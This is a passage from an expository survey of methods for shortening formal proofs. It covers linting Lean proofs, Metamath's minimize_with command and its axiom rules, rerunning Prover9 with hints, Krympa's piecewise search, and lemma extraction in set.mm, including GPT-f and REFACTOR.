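The `show` line states the current goal and changes nothing. Under a planned change to `show`, the linter would have flagged this line, and Arnez asked whether to make an exception so that authors could keep such lines as checkpoints. A script that deletes whatever the linter flags should make the same exception if people will read the result.

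### How much linting removes from machine-written proofs

Before giving any proof to their model, Gu and colleagues deleted the tactics that Lean's unused-tactic linter flagged. They also linted a second set of proofs. To produce these, they sampled 64 rewrites of each original proof and gave the ones that Lean rejected, with the error messages, to the prover Goedel-Prover-V2 to repair. The table shows average lengths in tokens.

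| Proofs | Before linting | After linting | Reduction in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, original | 334 | 302 | 10% |
| miniF2F, repaired | 644 | 576 | 11% |
| PutnamBench, original | 1,468 | about 1,360 | 7% |
| PutnamBench, repaired | 877 | 788 | 10% |

Linting alone removes roughly a tenth of the tokens. Gu and colleagues' full system shortened the original proofs to an average of 75 tokens on miniF2F and 811 on PutnamBench, so the linter accounted for about an eighth of the total saving on miniF2F and a sixth on PutnamBench. That is a worthwhile saving for a step that takes so little work and seldom removes anything useful to a reader.

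Even after linting, few repaired proofs were shorter than the best rewrite the model had already found. On miniF2F, linting raised the number that were shorter from 76 to 137 of the 2,840 successful repairs (under 5%). On PutnamBench, it raised the number from 5 to 11 of 613. The repairs were often longer than the original proofs, and Gu and colleagues got better results by sampling more rewrites instead.

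### Arguments in which every step is used

Deletion can only produce proofs whose text is already contained in the original. For example, a proof that n(n + 1) is always even might treat even n and odd n separately, write n as 2k or 2k + 1, expand the product and factor out a 2 in each case. Every step is needed, and removing either case leaves a goal unproved. A library lemma may state the whole result, so that one line citing it would be enough. But deletion cannot produce that line, because the lemma's name does not appear in the original proof.

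Finding the shorter proof means replacing the old steps with something new. The Metamath minimizer tries earlier theorems from the library as replacements. For Lean, Mathlib's *Tactic analysis framework* can report when two rewriting commands could be merged into one, or when the tactic `grind` could replace three or more tactics without using more heartbeats.

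## Minimizing Metamath proofs against the library

A theorem in set.mm, Metamath's main library, can cite any theorem that comes before it. A contributor who overlooks a suitable theorem proves part of it again. The command `minimize_with` searches a finished proof for such passages and replaces them with a citation. It is part of metamath.exe, Norman Megill's program for writing and checking Metamath proofs.

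### How the command searches

The user gives a pattern of theorem names to try, usually `*` for all of them. The command takes the matching earlier theorems one at a time and does the following:

1. It looks for a step in the proof that the theorem could justify. The theorem's conclusion has to turn into that step's formula when the command substitutes for its variables.
2. It looks for the theorem's hypotheses, after the same substitution, among the formulas that the proof establishes on the way to that step.
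3. If it finds them all, it replaces the old derivation of the step with a citation of the theorem, and keeps the change if the proof has become shorter.

It skips theorems marked "New usage is discouraged" and theorems in other people's mathboxes, the sections at the end of set.mm where contributors keep their own work.

Modus ponens is the rule that gives B from A and A → B. In Metamath it is an axiom with two hypotheses and one conclusion, as Polu, in *Introduction to OpenAI's Proof Assistant for Metamath*, explains, and its label is `ax-mp`. Suppose a proof uses it twice in a row:

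```
1  P                 hypothesis
2  Q                 hypothesis
3  P → (Q → R)       hypothesis
4  Q → R             ax-mp, from 1 and 3
5  R                 ax-mp, from 2 and 4
```

The library theorem `mp2` gives χ from φ, ψ and φ → (ψ → χ). When the command tries `mp2` on line 5, it substitutes R for χ. Line 3 then matches the third hypothesis, with P for φ and Q for ψ, and lines 1 and 2 match the other two. The command can now derive R directly from lines 1 to 3, so it removes line 4.

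The full saving is larger than one line, because a Metamath proof also contains steps that build the formulas for each substitution. Metamath users call the lines shown above essential steps to distinguish them from these. The library stores proofs in a compressed form, with the cited labels in brackets and then, in a proof this short, one letter for each step:

```
( wi ax-mp ) BCEABCGDFHH
( mp2 ) ABCDEFG
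```

The proof falls from 11 steps to seven and from 24 characters to 15. (`wi` builds an implication.)

The command judges proofs by their compressed size in bytes, so the length of a theorem's name affects the result. Gu and colleagues' token count for Lean avoids this. In Megill's *Proposal for on-going proof minimization* (2020), a thread on the Metamath mailing list, Alexander van der Vekens describes two changes that would not help a reader. In one, the command used the theorem `fnvinran`, which was identical to the existing `ffvelrnda` except for its shorter label. In the other, a replacement saved bytes but left the proof with the same 139 steps, 23 of them essential.

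### Why the order of trials matters

Each accepted replacement changes the proof that the next theorem has to match. Extend the example with another hypothesis, R → S, and a third use of `ax-mp` to derive S. The proof now passes through Q → R, then R, then S. Two library theorems could shorten it:

- `mp2` can derive R from P, Q and P → (Q → R), which removes the line Q → R.
- `mp2b` gives χ from φ, φ → ψ and ψ → χ. It can derive S from Q, Q → R and R → S, which removes the line R.

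Whichever of `mp2` and `mp2b` is tried first deletes a line that the other needs. The full original proof has 15 steps. Trying `mp2` first leaves 11 and trying `mp2b` first leaves 13, and neither theorem can shorten either result further.

The command therefore goes through the library twice, once forwards and once backwards, and keeps the better result. Megill (2020), in *Full 'minimize' run on set.mm*, says the two directions typically don't differ much. The command tries only two of the many possible orders, so another order might give a shorter proof. Like deletion, minimization finds a proof that its own moves can't improve, which need not be the shortest.

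### Fewer steps and fewer axioms

A shorter proof can depend on more axioms, because a theorem it cites may depend on them, and the checker will still accept the proof. This matters to people who study which axioms a theorem needs. For example, a proof that avoids the axiom of choice shows that the theorem holds without that axiom, but a shorter proof that uses the axiom does not show this.

Before August 2019, a plain `minimize_with *` could bring in new axioms whenever they made the proof shorter. Users could prevent this with a qualifier but sometimes forgot to. Megill (2019), in *'minimize_with' command in metamath.exe*, called the old behavior dangerous and reversed the default. The command now refuses any theorem that depends on an axiom or definition that the proof doesn't already use. For everyday work he recommended:

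```
minimize_with * / allow_new_axioms * / no_new_axioms_from ax-*
```

The first qualifier lifts the restriction, and the second restores it for statements whose labels start with `ax-`, the prefix for axioms. The shortened proof may therefore use new definitions but not new axioms.

Two other qualifiers, `/except` and `/forbid`, look similar. In the thread *ex-natded5.3i used on minimize*, started by van der Vekens (2019), Megill explained the difference using `a1i`, a basic theorem that another theorem, `syl`, depends on. With `/except a1i`, the command avoids `a1i` but may still use `syl`. With `/forbid a1i`, it always avoids both. With `/no_new_axioms_from a1i`, it avoids both unless the original proof already depends on `a1i`.

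A bug introduced in November 2019 and found in early 2020 showed what these rules prevent. The library has a theorem `axdc`, which derives the axiom of dependent choice from the axiom of choice, and an axiom `ax-dc`, which assumes dependent choice. David Starner noticed that the command had shortened the proof of `axdc` to a citation of `ax-dc`. This proof is valid, but it defeats the purpose of the theorem. According to Megill, the program listed the proof's existing axioms only once, and it could do so after inserting the first replacement. It then treated any new axiom in that replacement as one the proof already used, although it rejected new axioms in later replacements. Megill fixed the bug the same day, but a run over the whole library had just begun, and the volunteers had to start again.

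Three years later, Benoit (2023) reported the opposite problem in *A bug in the MINIMIZE_WITH command ?*. The command had missed a one-step proof that another command found easily. Gino Giotto replied that this was not a bug, because the one-step proof cited a theorem that depends on `ax-13`, a technical axiom about variables, and the longer proof did not depend on that axiom.

set.mm can keep two versions of a proof when both are of interest. In the thread on the full run, Benoit says that Wolf Lammen had been reducing the axioms that some basic theorems need. Benoit had insisted on keeping the shorter proofs that use more axioms, under labels ending in `ALT`.

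### From whole-library runs to individual contributors

For years, volunteers minimized the entire library in one go, usually every year or two and sometimes less often. In February 2020 Megill divided the work into 60 jobs. Thirty-two covered about 1,000 theorems each, and volunteers reported that several of these took roughly 8 to 20 hours each. The other 28 each handled one long proof. Their running times, adjusted to a common processor speed in Megill's table, total about 880 hours, including 201 for a single geometry lemma. The whole effort took several weeks.

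The savings varied widely. Megill reported in 2019 that Benoit had occasionally cut new mathbox proofs by up to 40%. The logs of the 2020 run contain much larger cuts, such as one that reduced the proof of `hashssle` from 370 bytes to 19. That theorem was a special case of `hashss`, and Megill responded that the library should delete `hashssle`. At the other extreme, two replacements in `fourierdlem48`, a proof of nearly 19,000 bytes, saved 28 and 16 bytes. These individual cases don't give an average for the library.

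In December 2020 Benoit suggested requiring contributors to minimize their proofs before submitting them, so that full runs could be less frequent. Megill had tried such a rule about a decade earlier, but some people forgot and one objected that it was too much work. Megill proposed marking each new proof as minimized or pending instead, but dropped the idea because other contributors disliked the clutter. An automatic check on each submission was impractical because minimizing a very large proof can take days. Contributors were therefore strongly encouraged to minimize their proofs, but not required to. David A. Wheeler argued for automating the full runs, and also drafted a guideline that most proofs should have at most 200 essential steps, partly to keep minimization fast.

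Van der Vekens and Wheeler both pointed out another flaw in marking proofs as minimized. The command can only use existing theorems, so a useful new theorem can make it possible to shorten old proofs again. To keep up with less work, Benoit proposed that volunteers minimize new and changed theorems against the whole library, and everything else only against the new and changed ones.

This had happened on a small scale in 2019. Van der Vekens found that the command kept shortening his proofs with `ex-natded5.3i`, a theorem from a section of teaching examples. He added a copy to the main part of the library as `jccir`, along with a mirror-image version. Benoit then used the two to minimize existing proofs that cited `jca`, the theorem they often replace. Megill's test for adding such a theorem was whether it would save more space in other proofs than it takes up.

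### Does minimization make proofs harder to follow?

In *Why would proof shortening be useful?*, Klooster (2020) asked the mailing list why people put so much effort into making proofs short. He thought proofs were meant to communicate, and that their structure gives a reader some understanding. He thought most shortened proofs, especially automatically shortened ones, would lack that structure and "only be correct". He did not object to reducing the number of dependencies.

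Megill replied that simple uses of `minimize_with` almost always make a proof cleaner. When he wrote proofs quickly, he often left in needless conversions, such as turning "A if and only if B" into "B if and only if A", and the command removed them. He also said that Metamath proofs are only partly for communicating with people. He valued the assurance of a computer check at least as much, and shorter proofs make checking and loading the library faster.

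Van der Vekens's 2019 thread contains a real pair of proofs that can test both claims. The passage shows that if R is a ring, then R is a group (under addition) and its zero, written 0, belongs to its set of elements, Base(R). Here is the original, with the formulas partly in words:

```
1  R is a ring → R is a group                        rnggrp
2  R is a ring → R is a group                        rnggrp
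3  Base(R) = Base(R)                                 eqid
4  0 is the identity element of R                    hypothesis
5  R is a group → 0 is in Base(R)                    grpidcl, from 3 and 4
6  R is a ring → 0 is in Base(R)                     syl, from 2 and 5
7  R is a ring → R is a group and 0 is in Base(R)    jca, from 1 and 6
```

And here is the version that the command produced:

```
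1  R is a ring → R is a group                        rnggrp
2  Base(R) = Base(R)                                 eqid
3  0 is the identity element of R                    hypothesis
4  R is a group → 0 is in Base(R)                    grpidcl, from 2 and 3
5  R is a ring → R is a group and 0 is in Base(R)    ex-natded5.3i, from 1 and 4
```

The shorter version loses two lines. One was an exact duplicate, which supports Megill. The other, line 6 of the original, was a genuine intermediate result, so Klooster was right that shortening removes some structure. The reader loses very little here, because the last line contains the same fact. The name `ex-natded5.3i` was arguably a bigger obstacle, since it doesn't describe the step.

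The command matches formulas that are already in the proof, so a minimized proof normally follows the original argument with some intermediate results left out. This change is much less drastic than replacing an argument with a brute-force search, as some of the shortened Lean proofs did.

Klooster's objection is stronger when a proof is kept for its method. In the 2020 logs, the command reduced `dral1ALT`, an alternative proof kept for comparison, from 81 bytes to 16 by citing the main theorem, `dral1`, so the comparison would have been lost. Set.mm protects such proofs with the note "Proof modification is discouraged", but someone has to add it, and Benoit found six alternative proofs in that part of the library without it.

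Most people who replied to Klooster agreed with Megill. Lammen said he had cut several proofs of around 50 essential steps roughly in half and found the results far more readable, and that shortening also led to a better order of theorems and reusable lemmas. Richard Penner described the theorem `intss`, which says that if A is contained in B, then the intersection of B is contained in the intersection of A. Its 1999 proof was a ten-step technical argument about elements. The new proof takes five steps, treats A and B alike, and no longer relies on a class of all sets. But it uses a different argument, so the example shows little about what `minimize_with` does to a proof.

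Everyone in the discussion judged from experience and already read Metamath fluently. No one asked a group of readers to compare the two versions of a proof. The evidence is good enough to trust routine minimization of ordinary proofs, but it doesn't show that a newcomer finds the shorter versions easier.

### GPT-f and later machine shortening

Some of the proofs under discussion came from GPT-f, a language model that OpenAI trained to prove Metamath theorems. Given a goal, it proposes a theorem to apply and the substitutions to make. It can therefore find a new proof of a result, while `minimize_with` tries to shorten the existing one. Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever report in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020) that GPT-f found 23 proofs shorter than those in set.mm, and that the library adopted them. They looked for similar contributions from deep-learning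 provers to the HOL Light, Coq and HOL4 libraries, and believed theirs were the first.

The full minimization run finished on 5 March 2020, and by 27 March the mailing list was discussing OpenAI's shortened proofs, so GPT-f had presumably found savings that the minimizer missed. The 23 shortened proofs had a tiny effect on set.mm as a whole, which contained about 38,000 theorems.

Members of the community received the proofs well. Megill looked at what he called a random example, `2exp6` (the theorem that 2⁶ = 64), and found OpenAI's proof much easier to read than the old one. He said time would tell about the rest, and that a short but cryptic proof would interest him because it might contain a new technique. Mario Carneiro thought machine-learned proofs were very unlikely to be harder to understand than the originals, because a model picks up human habits of style. He expected bad short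 proofs to come from exhaustive search instead. GPT-f learned from proofs that people had written, so his prediction may not hold for provers that learn mainly from a reward for correctness, such as Seed-Prover.

OpenAI also gave the community an online proof assistant based on GPT-f, which its researchers had used to formalize more than 200 theorems and exercises. They hoped to improve the model with feedback from users.

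The next large batch came from a much simpler program. Ieskov (2023), in *shorter proofs for some theorems in set.mm*, announced shorter proofs of 108 theorems, 47 of them in the main part of the library. He found them by accident while testing software that converted proofs from one format to another and back. He was almost sure the proofs got shorter because, when a proof derived the same formula twice, the program reused the first derivation it read, which was sometimes the shorter one. The program processed all of set.mm in about three minutes on his laptop.

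Not all 108 were useful. Ieskov had checked only the first five with metamath.exe when he posted. Some of the others were old versions that the library would soon delete, or proofs whose authors had discouraged changes. Benoit found that one "shorter" proof was the existing proof, which was poorly compressed in the library. Wheeler welcomed the results and asked for them in small batches, so that reviewers could accept some while they considered others. Ieskov began submitting the proofs for the main part and left the mathboxes to their owners. He also suggested changing the program to always reuse the shortest derivation, but postponed that work to finish his own proof assistant.

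Some Metamath users also treat shortness as a goal in itself. The file `pmproofs.txt`, which is separate from set.mm, collects the shortest known proofs of a list of theorems in propositional logic. In a February 2025 post to the mailing list, *Massive improvements found for pmproofs.txt and 1-base challenge*, samiro.d... (2025) reported shortening 38 of these proofs by a total of 1,430 steps.

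## Running a theorem prover again from a known proof

Deleting steps and citing library theorems both keep most of the original argument. Another option is to search for the whole proof again, using the first proof as a guide. This method comes from work with first-order automated provers such as Otter and its successor Prover9, both written by William McCune. Given axioms and a goal, these programs assume the goal is false and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction.

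A prover normally reports the first proof it finds. In *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving*, Kinyon (2018) writes that in his experience this proof is never simple, and he describes how he shortens such proofs. He is a mathematician who has used provers in nearly all his research since 2000.

### How hints steer the search

In the algebra problems that Kinyon discusses, each step of a proof is an equation or the denial of one. Prover9 keeps a waiting list of equations and a list of those already in use. It repeatedly moves one equation from the waiting list to the other, combines it with the equations there, and adds the results to the waiting list. By default it picks about four light equations for every old one. An equation's weight is its number of symbols, not counting parentheses, so (x * y) * z = x * (y * z) has weight 11.

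A hint is an equation that the user expects to be a step toward a proof. Prover9 selects derived equations that match a hint before those that match none. An equation matches a hint if it is the hint itself or more general. For example, x * y = y * x matches the hint x * (y * z) = (y * z) * x because the hint is a special case of it.

Robert Veroff developed hints in the 1990s, and he and others have often used them to prove difficult theorems. The user first proves an easier version of the theorem, perhaps with an extra assumption, and then supplies the steps of that proof as hints for proving the original. In an example from Prover9's manual (2009), this two-step method takes about a quarter as long as proving the theorem directly. A companion program, Prooftrans, converts a finished proof into a list of hints.

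Hints also help with a theorem that Prover9 has already proved. Using the steps of the known proof as hints changes the order in which Prover9 selects equations, and a small change early in the search can lead to a very different proof. Kinyon calls a proof stable if this second run finds essentially the same proof again. He says that first proofs are usually very unstable.

### Kinyon's procedure

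Kinyon's technique works as follows:

1. Run Prover9 on the theorem, and turn every step of the resulting proof into a hint.
2. Run it again with these hints, leaving everything else unchanged.
3. Replace the hints with the steps of the new proof, and repeat.
4. After a few rounds, set a weight limit just below the heaviest equation in the latest proof. Prover9 then discards anything heavier, so the next proof has to do without that equation. The user must also turn on the setting `limit_hint_matchers`, because otherwise the limit doesn't apply to equations that match hints.
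5. Keep lowering the limit and reusing each new proof until Prover9 can't find a proof at all. Then go back to the lowest limit that worked and continue from there.

He demonstrates it on a theorem about loops, which are algebraic structures similar to groups but without the associative law. In the table, length is the number of inferences, not counting rewrites, and level is the length of the longest chain of inferences from an assumption to the contradiction.

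| Weight limit | Length | Level | Heaviest equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, no hints | 470 | 43 | 87 |
| Default | 265 | 42 | 49 |
| Default | 236 | 39 | 49 |
| 48 | 192 | 33 | 41 |
| 40 | 216 | 35 | 39 |
| 38 | 205 | 33 | 34 |
| 33 | 195 | 29 | 34 |
| 30 | 183 | 30 | 34 |
| 24, after more rounds | 150 | 40 | 34 |
| 24, after briefly changing how Prover9 selects hints | 150 | 29 | 34 |

The last column stays at 34 because two of the theorem's assumptions have that weight, and Prover9 doesn't apply the limit to assumptions.

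The proof's length fell by 68% in all, and nearly two-thirds of the reduction came from the first repeat, in which only the hints were new. A later run with the limit lowered to 40 produced a longer proof, but Kinyon carried on because he could always return to the 192-step version. With a limit below 24, Prover9 ran out of equations without finding a proof.

The procedure has no natural stopping point. Kinyon calls the final proof the simplest he found in a "casual hunt". He suggests letting a script run the procedure for a long time and then picking the simplest proof.

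Each round requires a new search, which can fail or produce a worse proof. In this example, though, finding the first proof took most of the work, and the later searches were much smaller. Prover9 selected 935 equations before it found the original proof and only 169 before it found the second.

Changing the term ordering, which governs how Prover9 uses equations to simplify terms, can also lead the search to a different proof. In *Commutativity theorems for groups and semigroups*, Araújo and Kinyon (2017) changed it for a 174-step proof and, without using hints, got a different proof that was 19 steps shorter. *Loops with abelian inner mapping groups* (2015) describes `p9loop`, a utility that automates a series of Prover9 searches. It takes an input file with hints and a list of term orderings, and it lets later searches use the progress of earlier ones. Its purpose there was to find new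 proofs, but Kinyon's procedure also needs repeated searches of this kind.

### Veroff's and Wos's earlier results

Kinyon's paper gives only one worked example, but others had already shortened proofs in similar ways. Veroff (1996), in *Using Hints to Increase the Effectiveness of an Automated Reasoning Program*, looked for a short proof of a law in propositional logic:

```
(x → (y → z)) → (y → (x → z))
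```

His first proof had 13 steps. He used it as hints for a second run, with an inference rule that can combine several steps into one, and got a proof equivalent to nine ordinary steps. For the third run he went back to the ordinary rule, took his hints from the nine-step proof, and got a proof with eight steps.

In another experiment, Veroff gave Otter all 63 steps of a known proof as hints and set it to keep only formulas equivalent to a hint. Otter confirmed the proof. When Veroff no longer required it to process formulas in the order it had generated them, Otter found a proof using only 58 of the 63 steps. The original proof used every step, so removing unused steps would not have shortened it. Otter eliminated five steps by deriving some of the others differently.

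Larry Wos of Argonne National Laboratory used a related device called a resonator. A resonator is also a formula that guides the search, but the program ignores which variable is which and compares only the shape. A resonator made from x * y = y * x would match x * x = y * y, which means something very different. Veroff tried hints on several of Wos's problems and reports that they did at least as well as resonators on all of them, though he tried too few problems to settle which works better. *Finding Proofs in Tarskian Geometry* (2016) recommends resonators for shortening an existing proof.

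Wos (2002), in *A Spectrum of Applications of Automated Reasoning*, describes several ways to start from a proof and look for a simpler one:

- **Tighter limits.** Like Kinyon, Wos sets the maximum weight below that of the heaviest formula in the existing proof. He also does this with the number of distinct variables in a formula.
- **Blocking.** A program called `otter-loop` runs a series of searches, each of which forbids a different step of the known proof. Unlike simple deletion, this gives Otter a chance to find a way around the missing step.
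- **Cramming.** Suppose a theorem has three parts and one of them has a much longer proof than the others. Wos looks for proofs of the two easier parts that reuse as many steps of the long proof as possible. In one case the whole proof became shorter although the proof of one part grew from 10 steps to 35, presumably because it shared most of those steps with another part.

Rerunning a prover can make a proof much shorter, but it may take a lot of work. In the 1930s the logician Jan Łukasiewicz stated without proof that a certain 23-symbol formula is enough to derive all of propositional logic. Otter found a 200-step proof, and Wos needed more than a year of intermittent work to reduce it to 50 steps. *Experiments concerning the automated search for elegant proofs*, an Argonne report, describes a similar series of runs that replaced a known 816-step proof in Boolean algebra with a 100-step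 one.

### Searching for each part separately

A recent tool called Krympa breaks the known proof into pieces and searches for a new proof of each one. Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule (2026), in *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)*, built it in response to a challenge from the mathematician Terence Tao. His Equational Theories Project studies which equations about a single binary operation imply which others. For one pair, the prover Vampire had found a 62-step proof that nobody could make sense of, and Tao asked for an alternative:

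```
assume:  x = x ◇ (y ◇ ((z ◇ x) ◇ y))
prove:   x = x ◇ (y ◇ (z ◇ (x ◇ z)))
```

Krympa first converts Vampire's proof by contradiction into a direct proof. It then uses Vampire and another prover, Twee, to prove every intermediate equation again in three ways. The first search may use only the original assumption, so it can find a completely new route. The second may also use the earlier equations in the proof. The third tries to prove a more general statement, made by replacing parts of the equation with variables. If that statement is true, its proof may be shorter. Finally, Krympa tries many combinations of the resulting pieces, runs both provers again to connect them, and keeps the shortest complete proof.

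The result has 20 steps, 13 from Twee and seven from Vampire. Twee's own proof of the theorem had 137 steps, so a prover that does badly on the whole problem can still supply most of a short proof. Kondylidou and colleagues also tested Krympa on 1,431 other implications from the project and report good results. The most striking reduction, from 151 steps to 10, was not typical.

### Why length alone does not settle simplicity

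Kinyon uses length as his measure, but he doesn't claim that it defines simplicity. He lists several other properties that a full account should consider:

- **The shape of the proof.** If each step is a point and arrows show which steps it depends on, a proof with fewer paths leading out of the axioms seems intuitively simpler. Kinyon expects this to go largely with length.
- **The weight of the equations.** A proof with many long equations is harder to take in, so the maximum or average weight might count.
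- **Backward steps.** Provers can reason from the assumptions, or backwards from the denial of the goal. Mathematicians tend to prefer proofs that only go forwards, and they particularly dislike a mixture.

In Kinyon's experience these properties usually improve as the length falls, but not always. The 192-step proof in his table contains an equation of weight 41, while every derived equation in the 195-step proof has a weight of at most 33. Kinyon leaves open which proof is simpler. He thinks the answer depends on the context, and compares the task to finding the best balance between several measures. Wos similarly says that avoiding a powerful lemma spares the reader from mastering its proof but may make the main proof longer.

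Another weakness of Prover9's step count is that it leaves out rewrites, in which the program uses known equations to simplify a new one. A proof with fewer counted steps may therefore contain more rewriting. Kinyon mentions this problem but doesn't give the number of rewrites in each of his proofs, so the true reduction may differ from 68%.

David Hilbert considered including a problem about the simplicity of proofs in his 1900 lecture, but left it out. Kinyon says it is still an open question what a reasonable measure of simplicity would be.

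### Turning a machine proof into a paper proof

A proof from one of these provers is still a list of single inferences, however short it becomes. Kinyon's final proof has 150 substitutions of one equation into another and does not distinguish the main ideas from routine algebra. Kondylidou and colleagues note that Lean's tactics could combine several such steps into one, but each of their own 20 steps is a single rewrite.

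Arthan and Oliva (2019), in *Studying Algebraic Structures using Prover9 and Mace4*, show what it takes to get from such a list to a proof that people can read. They were studying hoops, structures with an operation ⊕ that resembles addition and an operation ⊖ that resembles subtraction. Writing N(x) for 1 ⊖ x, they wanted to know whether

```
N(N(x ⊖ y)) = N(N(x)) ⊖ N(N(y))
```

Prover9 found a proof of about 177 steps in just over 100 minutes. Arthan and Oliva read it and noticed that certain expressions kept coming up, such as x ⊖ (x ⊖ y) and N(x) ⊕ (x ⊖ y). They gave each its own symbol and collected six simple facts about the new operations. With those facts as extra axioms, Prover9 needed only about 10 minutes and 132 steps, although the step count leaves out the proofs of the six facts.

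The new symbols also made it easier to see what some steps meant. Here is one equation from the second proof, first as Prover9 derived it (apart from the symbols for the operations) and then in the new notation:

```
(x ⊖ y) ⊕ (1 ⊖ x) = (y ⊖ x) ⊕ (1 ⊖ y)
x ↓ y = y ↓ x
```

In the new form, the equation clearly means that the order of x and y doesn't matter. Arthan and Oliva picked out the steps that were interesting in their own right, made them into lemmas, and wrote a short proof of each. They identified as crucial the lemma that N(x ⊖ N(N(x))) always equals 1. With these lemmas, the main calculation takes only five lines. They also left out some routine details, which they mark as easy.

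They did the same for a harder theorem about ⊕. Prover9's original proof had 624 steps and took almost seven hours. After they extracted the right lemmas and supplied them, Prover9 could prove the theorem in a fraction of a second.

Araújo and Kinyon's 174-step proof shows that a group is commutative if all squares commute with each other and all cubes do too. They wanted the same result for any two powers p and q with no common factor, but Prover9 can't reason about an arbitrary exponent. So they had it prove several special cases, compared the proofs, and noticed that many steps were similar. From these they formulated a more general lemma about an unspecified function g, which covers every choice of p and q and takes about a page to prove.

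They also found places where a reader needs far less detail than Prover9 gives. Near the end of the 174-step proof, it derives this equation, in which y' is the inverse of y:

```
x * (y * (x * y')) = x * x
```

A person can cancel x on both sides and multiply by y on the right, which gives y * x = x * y. Prover9 took another 14 steps to derive that equation.

In both cases, mathematicians recognized the patterns in the prover's output. Arthan and Oliva wanted software to help separate out lemmas and introduce new notation, but in 2019 they considered fully automatic extraction of readable proofs a hard challenge for artificial intelligence.

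## Restructuring a proof with lemmas, definitions and a better order of steps

Arthan and Oliva made Prover9's output readable by picking out lemmas and giving symbols to recurring expressions. Programs can attempt both. They can also turn a proof by contradiction into a series of direct steps, or put a proof's steps in a better order. Reordering doesn't change a proof's length, and even a good lemma sometimes makes the text longer.

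### When a lemma pays for itself

If a proof derives the same thing several times, its author can prove it once as a lemma and cite the lemma each time. Wernhard and Zombori (2025), in *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms*, give a way to calculate what this saves. They treat a proof as a tree that links each step to the proofs of its premises, and they measure its size by counting the links. One of their examples is

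```
D(a, D(a, D(D(a, a), D(a, a))))
```

Here a is the axiom x → (y → x), and D(s, t) applies modus ponens to what s and t prove. Each of the five Ds has two links, so the size is 10. The piece D(a, a) occurs twice. Making it a lemma p reduces the total to 8:

```
p    = D(a, a)                  size 2
main = D(a, D(a, D(p, p)))      size 6
```

A lemma can also have hypotheses. D(a, V) takes any proved statement V and proves that everything implies it, which is the Metamath theorem `a1i`. With this as a second lemma q, the total is 7:

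```
q(V) = D(a, V)                  size 2
p    = q(a)                     size 1
main = q(q(D(p, p)))            size 4
```

The general rule, for a lemma whose proof uses each hypothesis once, is

```
saving = uses × (size − hypotheses) − size
```

Each use replaces the whole subproof with a citation that has one link per hypothesis. The last term is the size of the lemma's proof, which still has to be written out once. For q the saving is 3 × (2 − 1) − 2 = 1. A lemma with a proof of size 10 and two hypotheses adds 2 to the library's total proof size if it is cited once, but saves 6 if it is cited twice and 14 if it is cited three times. The formula doesn't count the lemma's statement, which a reader also has to understand.

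Factoring out lemmas doesn't remove pointless steps. In the example, D(p, p) only proves the axiom a again, so D(a, D(a, a)) proves the same theorem with a size of 4. It therefore makes sense to delete and minimize before looking for lemmas.

### How people and programs divide up set.mm

Wernhard and Zombori apply the same idea to a whole library, set.mm. They treat it as a grammar, a list of replacement rules in which each theorem's name stands for its proof. Replacing names until only axioms and basic rules remain gives a theorem's full proof. For the median theorem in the first 60% of set.mm, that proof would have more than 10⁵⁴ links, so the library's existing lemmas already compress it enormously.

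Lemmas evidently have purposes other than saving space. In this part of the library, 12% of the theorems that other proofs cite have a negative saving, so the library would be smaller without them. About 20% of all the theorems are cited only once. Wernhard and Zombori suggest that lemmas that save nothing are there to break up a longer proof.

To compare people's lemmas with a program's, they also took 17 well-known theorems, expanded their proofs completely, and had a compression program find new lemmas from scratch. The program's version was larger than the original, with a size of 3,017 compared with 2,302. About a third of the statements in the program's version were already in set.mm, which is encouraging for a method that ignores what the formulas mean.

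Starting from the existing proofs instead, the program reduced the library's size by 7%, but the number of theorems rose by 40%, from 26,720 to 37,482. Each new lemma saved about 11 links on average, and a reader would have over 10,000 more statements to look up. Even among the lemmas that saved the most links, the majority just combined two existing theorems.

### Searching for repeated passages

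A much simpler search started on the Metamath mailing list in July 2022. In *Finding lemmata which minimize set.mm*, savask (2022) looked for sequences of two to seven theorem names that occur in many proofs and together derive a single statement. Each sequence's score was its length minus one, multiplied by the number of theorems it occurred in, which roughly estimates the bytes a new lemma would save.

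One sequence of four names had a score of 93, from an estimated saving of three in each of 31 theorems. The corresponding lemma is that restricting a topology to its whole space changes nothing. Jim Kingdon added it to the library as `toponrestid`, and the minimizer then used it to save 2,577 bytes, almost 30 times the estimate. One proof shrank from 172 bytes to 98, a saving of 74 rather than the estimated three.

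Another sequence produced a lemma with five hypotheses and no obvious meaning. Van der Vekens tried it on the library, stopped the run after it had shortened more than 100 proofs, and proposed adding the lemma. savask objected that, even if it saved a few kilobytes, a lemma that makes no mathematical sense would make the proofs that cite it harder to read.

A frequent pattern can also be a sign that proofs are overlooking an existing theorem. Many proofs derived "2 is a real number and 2 > 0" from two separate theorems. Van der Vekens reconstructed the lemma, but then noticed that set.mm already had a theorem that 2 is a positive real. The better repair was to rewrite the proofs by hand to use that theorem, a change `minimize_with` had not found. Benoit warned that adding a lemma can hide the chance for such a rewrite, because the pattern disappears from the proofs. He still generally preferred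 clear proofs with more reused lemmas to shorter, cryptic ones.

### Learning from the lemmas that people chose

Since counting repeats finds many lemmas that nobody wants, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *REFACTOR*, trained a neural network to imitate people's choices of lemmas. They took a proof from set.mm that cites a theorem and replaced the citation with the theorem's own proof. The network then had to mark which steps of the longer proof came from the inserted proof. It received each proof as a graph and classified every node separately.

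The largest network marked every node correctly in 19.6% of cases when tested on theorems it had not seen as answers in training. A method that looked for frequent patterns recovered 1.7%. The network's result is good for such a strict test, in which a single wrong node counts as a failure, but most of its wrong answers were not valid proofs of anything.

Zhou and colleagues then ran the network on 22,017 original proofs to look for new theorems. It returned 365 valid pieces, but 302 were the whole proof. After the team removed these and the duplicates, 16 new theorems were left. They had an average of 733.5 possible uses each in the library, but one theorem had 8,594, two had none, and the other 13 averaged about 240.

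The network's wrong answers on the pasted proofs also included 1,907 valid new theorems. Of the 1,923 new theorems in total, 684 were useful. Citing those 684 shortened 14,092 of the library's 27,220 proofs and removed 407,539 nodes. Some of those nodes only build formulas, so readers presumably see a smaller saving.

The new theorems also helped an automatic prover. After training on the shortened library, it proved 632 of 2,720 test theorems, up from 557, and 31% of its proofs cited at least one new theorem.

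### Do learned lemmas get reused?

Other systems build a library of lemmas while they search for proofs. LEGO-Prover, for instance, uses a language model to prove competition problems in Isabelle and stores lemmas that might help with later problems. It solved more problems than earlier systems, which its designers attributed to the growing library.

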